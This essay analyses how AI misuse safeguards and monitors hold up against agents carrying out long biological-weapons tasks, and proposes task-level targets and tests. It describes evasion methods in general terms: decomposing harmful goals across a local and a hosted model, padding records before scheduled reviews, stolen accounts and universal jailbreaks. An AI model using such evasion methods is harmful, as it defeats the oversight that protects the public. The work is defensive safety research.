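In the attack that Brown and colleagues tested, a weak model that anyone can download received the harmful goal, split it into parts and combined the answers. The strong hosted model received only the parts. The weak model scored close to chance on the original questions, so the hosted model supplied most of the missing knowledge. The hosted model's provider could still refuse or flag the parts, but it never received the text that showed their purpose.

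If the downloaded model can do the whole task, the provider sees none of the work. The model's developer can train it to refuse, but can't check its calls, pause its work or ban its user. Wald's total stays at zero because the provider has no steps to count. Monitoring at OpenAI or Anthropic wouldn't affect the agent, though it might take longer or make more mistakes than a better hosted one.

The team's choice of questions shows how close this limit already was in 2025. To make sure that each question had an answer, they kept only those on which GPT-4.1 and two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, all agreed. Agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right, but an attacker with the expensive hardware that the largest open models need could have got the same answers to these 50 questions without sending any queries that a company could see.

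## What should safeguards have to achieve over a whole task?

A company can't guard a model that runs on someone else's computer, but it can decide how much protection to require for the models it hosts. Developers usually set their classifiers' thresholds and report the results for single exchanges. A requirement for the whole task would better reflect whether an attacker can complete it. Getting past one check is enough only if no later check stops the work in time, so an attacker who gets past 99 checks can still fail at the hundredth.

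In Redwood Research's worked case, the company catches 99.4% of misuse projects before they finish, and that rate can serve as a target. If a task goes through n independent checks and each catches a share d of misuse, the company reaches the target when 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ = 0.994.

| Independent checks in the task | Share of misuse each must catch |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5% |
| 30 | 16% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 5 | 64% |
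| 1 | 99.4% |

If a company checks only what people type, and an attacker's agent needs five instructions, the company has to catch 64% of misuse instructions instead of 5%. If the agent needs only one instruction, the check on it has to be almost perfect. The pattern is similar for a less demanding target. To catch 90% of projects, each check would need to catch about 2% of misuse if there were 100 checks, but 37% if there were five.

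Checking all 100 of the agent's calls brings the share of misuse each check must catch back to 5% only if the checks are independent. Suppose instead that jailbreaks vary in quality according to the Beta distribution, and that the correlation between any two checks stays the same as the company improves them. The average check then has to catch 14% of misuse if the dependence is moderate (a correlation of about 0.05) and 79% if it is strong (a correlation of 0.5). A company with 100 strongly dependent checks therefore needs each one to be better than if it had five independent checks, and it may find it easier to add a different kind of check than to improve the ones it has.

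### False stops in honest work

A company could catch more attackers by making every check stricter, but honest users run long tasks too, and each step is another chance for a false alarm. The table assumes that false alarms are independent and that a single one ends the run.

| False alarms per step | Harmless 100-step runs stopped | Harmless 500-step runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 32% | 85% |
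| 0.1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.05% | 5% | 22% |
| 0.002% | 0.2% | 1% |

Anthropic measured the rates of 0.38% and 0.05% on chat traffic, the first for its original published classifiers and the second for its newer ones. Cunningham and colleagues set several of their test systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One mistaken refusal in a thousand is a small nuisance in a chatbot, but at that rate per step an agent would lose 39% of its 500-step runs, making it close to useless for long work. Keeping the losses below 1% requires a rate of about 0.002% per step, or one mistake in 50,000 steps.

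That much caution lets more misuse through. Suppose a check's scores follow bell curves of equal width for harmful and harmless steps, and it catches 5% of harmful steps when its false-alarm rate is 0.1%. If the company raises the threshold to cut that rate to 0.002%, the check catches only about 0.4% of harmful steps. Over 100 independent harmful steps, the company would catch 32% of attackers instead of 99.4%.

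The company can avoid much of this trade-off by judging the scores together, as Wald's test does, rather than stopping the run whenever one score is high. On the same assumptions, a monitor that added up the scores from ten steps could catch about 99% of attackers while stopping 1% of honest tasks. The gain would be smaller in practice because real scores within a task would be correlated, but it is still a good reason to set the false-alarm limit per task rather than per step.

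Correlation lets attackers through, but it also means that the 39% is probably too high. In an extreme case, one run in a thousand sets off a false alarm at every step and the others never do. The false alarm rate still averages 0.1% per step, but the company stops only 0.1% of runs. The honest users it stops are likely to be biologists and chemists, and the agent would fail almost every time they used it for their real work. An average over all users would hide this, so a company should also measure false stops among scientists.

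Pausing a run does less damage than ending it, but someone or something has to review each pause. If a company hosted a million harmless 500-step runs a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step would produce about 500,000 pauses a day. A rate of 0.002% would produce 10,000, and if a person spent five minutes on each of those, the company would need about a hundred full-time reviewers. It could have a stronger model clear most of the pauses first, but that model might share the weaknesses of the one that raised the alarm.

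Another response is to slow the agent down. A Frontier Model Forum brief lists throttling as a proposed safeguard, in which the company secretly slows the model or gives the user useless or wrong information, but warns that this could severely mislead legitimate users. Slowing a suspicious agent openly would avoid misleading them and would reduce the one advantage an agent always has, its speed. If 100 steps took the agent two days instead of two hours, it would be only halfway through when a one-day review ended. Legitimate users would still get correct answers, but they would have to wait longer.

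### Checks before consequential steps

The company can also tolerate more false alarms from its best check if it saves that check for the few consequential steps in a long task, such as placing an order, sending instructions to an automated laboratory or running a biological design tool.

If a 500-step run contains five such steps, the company can allow each strong check a false-alarm rate of 0.2% and still stop only 1% of harmless runs. That rate is a hundred times the limit for checks on every step. But each of the five checks must catch 64% of misuse, even if they are independent. If scores follow bell curves, meeting both conditions requires an AUC of about 0.99. The prompt classifier that Brown and colleagues trained reached 0.89 on jailbreaks and 0.76 on biology questions that an attacker had split up. A check that reads the whole record should do better than one that reads a single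 prompt, but nobody has shown that it can reach about 0.99.

The check has to finish before the company sends the tool request. In Sharma and colleagues' contest, an error in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the output. Those tokens might only complete a paragraph in a chat, but an agent could use them to place an entire order.

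The extra computing seems manageable. If each strong check used ten times as much computing as an ordinary call, five of them would add 10% to a 500-call run. That is less than the 23.7% Anthropic's original classifiers added to every exchange, but well above the roughly 1% its current system adds.

The more serious objection is that an attacker can carry out the consequential steps themselves. For example, the agent can write an order that the attacker sends from their own email account. The company would see only text, so it would also have to treat the delivery of a finished plan as a consequential step, which is much harder to recognise than a request to a shop. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar difficulty with its proposal for controlling how language models work with biological design tools. These tools have so many possible uses that it is hard to define which ones to permit.

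### Fresh reviews at set points

Periodic reviews would help with tasks that have no obviously dangerous step. If a model reviewed the record after every 25 calls, a 100-call task would get four reviews. Assuming the reviews were independent, each would have to catch 72% of misuse for the four together to catch 99.4%.

Four checks aren't independent if they all read the same instruction. A review is more likely to notice what earlier checks missed if it uses a different model and sees only the agent's tool requests, their results and the files it wrote. The reviewer then sees little of the jailbreak's text, although some may remain in the files. The reviewer also doesn't see an honest biologist's explanation of their project, so this kind of review would probably raise more false alarms. The company could show the reviewer that explanation only after an alarm.

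An attacker who knows when reviews will happen can have the agent fill the record with harmless work just before each one. Scheduling reviews at random times makes this harder, and so does having each review cover the whole run so far.

Reviewing whole runs also raises a privacy problem that checking single prompts mostly doesn't, because a research agent's record may contain unpublished results, patient data and contracts. A company can have software read the records and show people only the flagged runs, but strangers will still read some honest users' work. That may lead some laboratories to use a downloaded model instead, where nobody checks the runs.

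### Who confirms a purchase?

Requiring a person to confirm each purchase is a sensible precaution against an agent that misunderstands its instructions, but it does much less against misuse, because the person who confirms is normally the user. The procurement manager in Moscow who had Claude look for suppliers would presumably have confirmed every order. A click also gives a classifier no new text to examine, so ten confirmations wouldn't give the company the ten chances to detect misuse that ten typed questions would.

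Confirmation helps against an attacker when somebody else has to give it, such as a university's purchasing office or the supplier. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that companies selling specialised equipment, or compiling databases of sensitive biological materials, should verify their customers' identity and legitimate purpose. Its brief also notes that stolen credentials and shell companies can defeat these checks, and that enforcement varies widely between countries. Even so, an attacker who had jailbroken the agent would still have to separately deceive whoever gives the confirmation.

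Safeguards can't require so many approvals that an agent stops being useful. A laboratory that lets an agent restock its shelves doesn't want to approve 40 deliveries of gloves and pipette tips, and people who have to approve everything will probably stop reading what they approve. Requiring approval only for a short list of sensitive items would preserve most of the benefit, provided an agent couldn't easily replace a listed item with several unlisted ones.

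### Verified access for biologists

None of these checks can tell from the text alone whether a question about a virus comes from a vaccine researcher or an attacker. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes that companies refuse ambiguous requests by default and give verified users access to particular categories of knowledge. In the paper's biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, laboratory protocols for gene editing require an identity check, and some questions about viral proteins require a biosafety certificate.

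Clever wording alone would no longer be enough for an attacker who splits a harmful question into innocent-looking parts, because many of the parts would fall into a restricted category that requires credentials. This restriction is more valuable when the attacker uses an agent, which can split the question and send the parts itself, with very little effort from the attacker.

The burden on honest users looks modest. Wybitul puts a one-time commercial identity check at under $2 per person. Even if a company required verification for every question about pathogens, only about 0.85% of queries would be affected, according to an estimate based on Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. Long agent runs would be affected more often, since each run makes many calls and any of them may touch on biology. But each user has to verify only once, whereas a false alarm can recur at every step.

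Wybitul argues that companies could start by asking for verification only where they now refuse, with no loss to honest users. A biologist could accept the refusal, as now, or prove their identity and get an answer. That argument seems right for a model like Fable 5, which Anthropic launched with almost all biology queries blocked. It is weaker for models that now answer most biology questions, because some people who get answers today would have to verify themselves first.

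Wybitul acknowledges that linking questions to real names creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. Certificates that exist only in some countries would shut out good researchers elsewhere, and approving those researchers manually would take staff and time. The proposal is also conceptual, and nobody has yet tested whether a classifier can sort outputs into the necessary categories reliably enough.

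Verifying a user's identity also doesn't establish what they intend. The people in Anthropic's five biological cases were working scientists, and many might have qualified for a certificate. One of the platforms in those cases passed access on to dozens of other people, which an identity check on the account holder wouldn't have prevented. A company should therefore keep its other safeguards running for verified users. Some of Anthropic's exemptions switch off its real-time classifiers. If verification switched off every classifier, a stolen account would be as useful to an attacker as a universal jailbreak. A narrower permission, say for one category of virology but not for unreviewed orders, would limit what a thief could do.

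### Tests that count answers

A company can't know whether its safeguards meet a requirement for whole tasks unless it tests them on whole tasks. But the best-known public tests of safeguards against weapons misuse measure answers to questions.

In their January 2025 paper, Sharma and colleagues had a model without safeguards answer each of the ten forbidden questions, and had a language model turn those answers into a list of key points for scoring participants' answers. Another language model counted how many of the points appeared in a participant's answer. The answer passed if it earned at least half of the average score of the model without safeguards.

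Participants submitted 113 reports. Nine contained more than six passing answers, but none matched the full detail of the unguarded model on more than five questions. The team thinks the best reports mainly exploited the grader. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others drew out very long answers that happened to include many of the listed points. The scores therefore probably overstate how much useful information the participants got.

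However, the guarded model was hardly usable. It refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, because the team had put robustness first. At that rate, a system would interrupt 94% of harmless five-query tasks if its mistakes were independent. The improved classifiers in the same paper cut the extra refusals to 0.38%, but the contest participants had not attacked those classifiers.

Sharma and colleagues also made a rough model of a whole project as a series of steps. They assumed that at each step an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer and otherwise gets partial information. The 60% comes from the most successful participant, who got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If every step requires a detailed answer, the attacker completes a ten-step process 0.6% of the time. The team concluded that the safeguards could reduce the help an attacker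 gets by several orders of magnitude, but called the model illustrative.

An agent that retries could weaken this result. Three independent tries at each step would raise the chance of a detailed answer from 60% to 94%, and the chance of finishing ten steps from 0.6% to 52%. The actual gain would be smaller because the tries would not be independent. The best participant had already combined several reports and still failed on four questions, which suggests that repeated asking doesn't produce some answers. The agent would also have to recognise which of its answers were incomplete, and its retries would give the company more activity to notice.

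The scoring has a bigger problem when applied to agents, because it rewards breadth. An attack that got an agent to complete one long task and nothing else would score like a narrow jailbreak that answered one question in ten, even though it might be all that someone who wants one weapon needs.

A task version of the contest would give participants a guarded agent with imitation tools and a set of complete tasks. Experts would compare the finished work with an unguarded agent's and judge whether a non-expert could use it. They couldn't keep the pass mark at half, because a plan that leaves out half its essential steps isn't useful, even though half the facts about a topic may be. The organisers should also record how many messages each participant sent, because a task that took 80 messages poses a very different problem for the company from one that took a single message.

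Cunningham and colleagues kept much of the question scoring in their later bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding weaknesses. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got passing answers to more than five of the eight questions. Four attacks on the older design got passing answers to all eight, after an average of 27 hours' work. One attack on the exchange classifier did the same, and it took 100 hours to find. Participants found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to a third system, which used a small classifier to select the input for a larger one.

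The hours would still be informative in a test of agents, but the other measures would need to change. An attack that answers exactly five questions doesn't count as high-risk, even if one of the answers was all a project lacked. In a test of agents, a single completed task should count. The number of vulnerabilities per thousand queries could also mislead. For the exchange classifier, the rate was one per 113,000 queries. If each query were an instruction that set off 100 model calls, the company could report one vulnerability per 11 million calls, and its system would look a hundred times safer but be no harder to break. A rate per attempted task would avoid this.

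Anthropic already tests its models on complete tasks. Its February 2026 Risk Report describes tests, developed with SecureBio and others, in which an agent works through the process of acquiring a pathogen from end to end, including the design of laboratory work. Anthropic set 0.8 as the score that calls for ASL-3 safeguards. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.91 on one task, counting the best of five attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.89 on another. Anthropic could run tasks of this kind with the classifiers on and a red team (people hired to attack the system) supplying the jailbreaks. The difference between scores with and without the safeguards would show how much they achieve over a whole task, which separate questions cannot show.

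To be 95% confident that its safeguards stop at least 99.4% of harmful tasks, a company would need about 500 test attempts without a single success. To show with the same confidence that they stop at least 90%, it would need 29. Repeating one jailbreak 500 times wouldn't count, because those attempts would tend to succeed or fail together. Few companies could recruit enough skilled attackers to test a 99.4% catch rate directly, so any claim of that kind will rest partly on assumptions about how the checks combine.

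### A safety case that counts hours

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring a whole project. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. The team, which included researchers from Redwood Research and AISI, imagined a developer whose model could help a novice with less than $30,000 cause large-scale harm.

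In their scheme, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the path to harm, and a red team tries to get the model to fulfil them. For each red team member, the developer plots the number of requests the model has fulfilled against the time the member has spent evading the safeguards. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds that time to the curve.

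The developer then works out how much the delay matters. Suppose a novice needs r answers and would get Q of them a day from a model without safeguards, and evading the safeguards for all r takes a further time E(r). The novice then needs

r/Q + E(r)

to reach the chance of success that an unguarded model would have given them after r/Q. Experts estimate how long novices are willing to keep trying, and from that the developer calculates how many would give up first.

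Suppose a novice needs 90 answers and can use three a day. The work would take 30 days without safeguards. If evading safeguards adds 60 days, the work takes 90 days, and many people would drop out. Putting the many-queries argument in terms of time means that the checks don't all have to be independent. If one jailbreak works for all 90 requests, the red team's curve will show the time needed for later requests falling to almost nothing.

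The curve would look quite different with agents. Suppose the attacker spends 50 hours, or about six working days, finding a jailbreak, and the agent then does the work of all 90 requests in an afternoon. The desk work takes about a week instead of 90 days. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice must spend at least two weeks on an attempt to succeed, and that nobody benefits from more than a fixed number of requests a day (three in their example). Both assumptions are reasonable for someone who reads each answer and acts on it, but an agent doesn't need the reading time. The assumptions therefore fail for the planning stage, but not necessarily for the whole project, because a project with months of laboratory work would still take longer than two weeks.

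The formula would still work if r counted completed tasks instead of answers. The red team would have to measure E(1), the time needed to get one full task past the safeguards. They would have to do this under realistic conditions, with bans and monitors working, since an agent that triggers a ban halfway through hasn't completed the task. The experts would have to estimate how much of the project one task replaces.

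The developer's response time would need the same treatment. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the company retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours and corrects any dangerous rise in risk within a month. They simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats every safeguard, and found that the risk took three months to become unacceptable, so a month was fast enough. That result depends on attempts taking a long time. They say their argument is hard to justify where a small number of requests can cause significant harm, and they leave open how to handle harms that happen too quickly for the developer to respond. They were writing about an assistant that answers requests, but an agent can put a project in either category by reducing the number of requests it needs or the time it takes.

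### Company policies

Companies' own standards partly concern outcomes and partly concern particular safeguards. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July addresses models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It recommends that every developer of such a model make a strong argument that using it will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This is effectively a standard for whole tasks, because it concerns what people end up doing rather than how many prompts a filter blocks.

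The details fit chatbots better than agents. A developer would need to show that its safeguards are difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent" with jailbreaks. Sustained circumvention matters when an attacker needs help for months, but an attacker with an agent may need only one afternoon. In its plan, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, but the public evidence of those classifiers' robustness comes from questions and answers. Sharma and colleagues noted that their contest left other uses untested. Anthropic could therefore keep its promise and still not know how its safeguards perform over a long agent run.

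For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends a higher standard, under which even well-funded teams would be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't commit to following them if its competitors don't. It expects to keep meeting the standard for known weapons, but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who adapt.

Other leading developers have similar frameworks. According to a Frontier Model Forum brief, all the Forum's member companies have published safeguards against large-scale misuse, typically refusal training and the monitoring of inputs and outputs. The brief adds that the frameworks do not specify which safeguards suit biological risks. Only some members' frameworks include monitoring a user's behaviour over time, which is the closest measure to a check on a whole task. The Forum classes identity checks and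 controls on biological design tools as experimental or proposed, so companies have mostly not yet promised to use the measures that look most useful against agents.

### The EU Code of Practice

Unlike these voluntary policies, the EU's AI Act legally requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning serious harms that could spread widely. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply, and companies that follow it are legally presumed to meet the corresponding duties.

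In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find that the Code's rules for identifying risks suit agents fairly well. Every provider has to assess the risk of CBRN weapons, test its model with the tools and software that people are likely to combine it with, and leave a safety margin for what the tests might miss. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider has to restrict the model or not release it.

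Gardhouse and colleagues are more critical of the Code's measures for reducing misuse. They argue that filters, refusals and robustness tests work best when misuse is one harmful request, and are far less effective when the harm comes from a long series of actions. External evaluations happen only at set intervals, so they may miss misuse that develops between them. The researchers think restricted access and gradual release are more promising, but point out that these measures give a provider no control over how people later build the model into agents.

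The criticism fits the most familiar safeguards, but not all those a provider could use. Exchange classifiers and monitors that follow a whole run already cover more than single requests, and the Code allows newer measures like these. The main example that Gardhouse and colleagues give, a hijacked advice agent that slowly manipulates its user, is harder to detect than many weapons tasks would be, because no single step in it need be dangerous. However, the Code offers little guidance on handling long sequences, so a provider could apparently satisfy it with safeguards that check one request at a time.

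The Act also requires little of the businesses that build agents on another company's model, although they often know best which calls belong to one task. Its duties on robustness, cybersecurity and risk management apply to them only if their product counts as high-risk, and many agents may not. The model's provider has stronger duties but may see only separate calls through its API. A rule requiring these businesses to label each call with the run it belongs to would let the provider monitor the calls together, at little cost to either company. An attacker who builds their own agent would ignore the rule or label the calls falsely, so the provider would still have to match calls by their content.

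EU officials could answer much of the criticism without changing the Act. They could use the Code to ask providers to report how many harmful tasks their red teams completed with all safeguards running, how many human messages each task took, and what share of long harmless runs the same safeguards stopped. A provider that reported only the first figure could improve it by refusing a large share of ordinary requests, as the 2025 prototype did.
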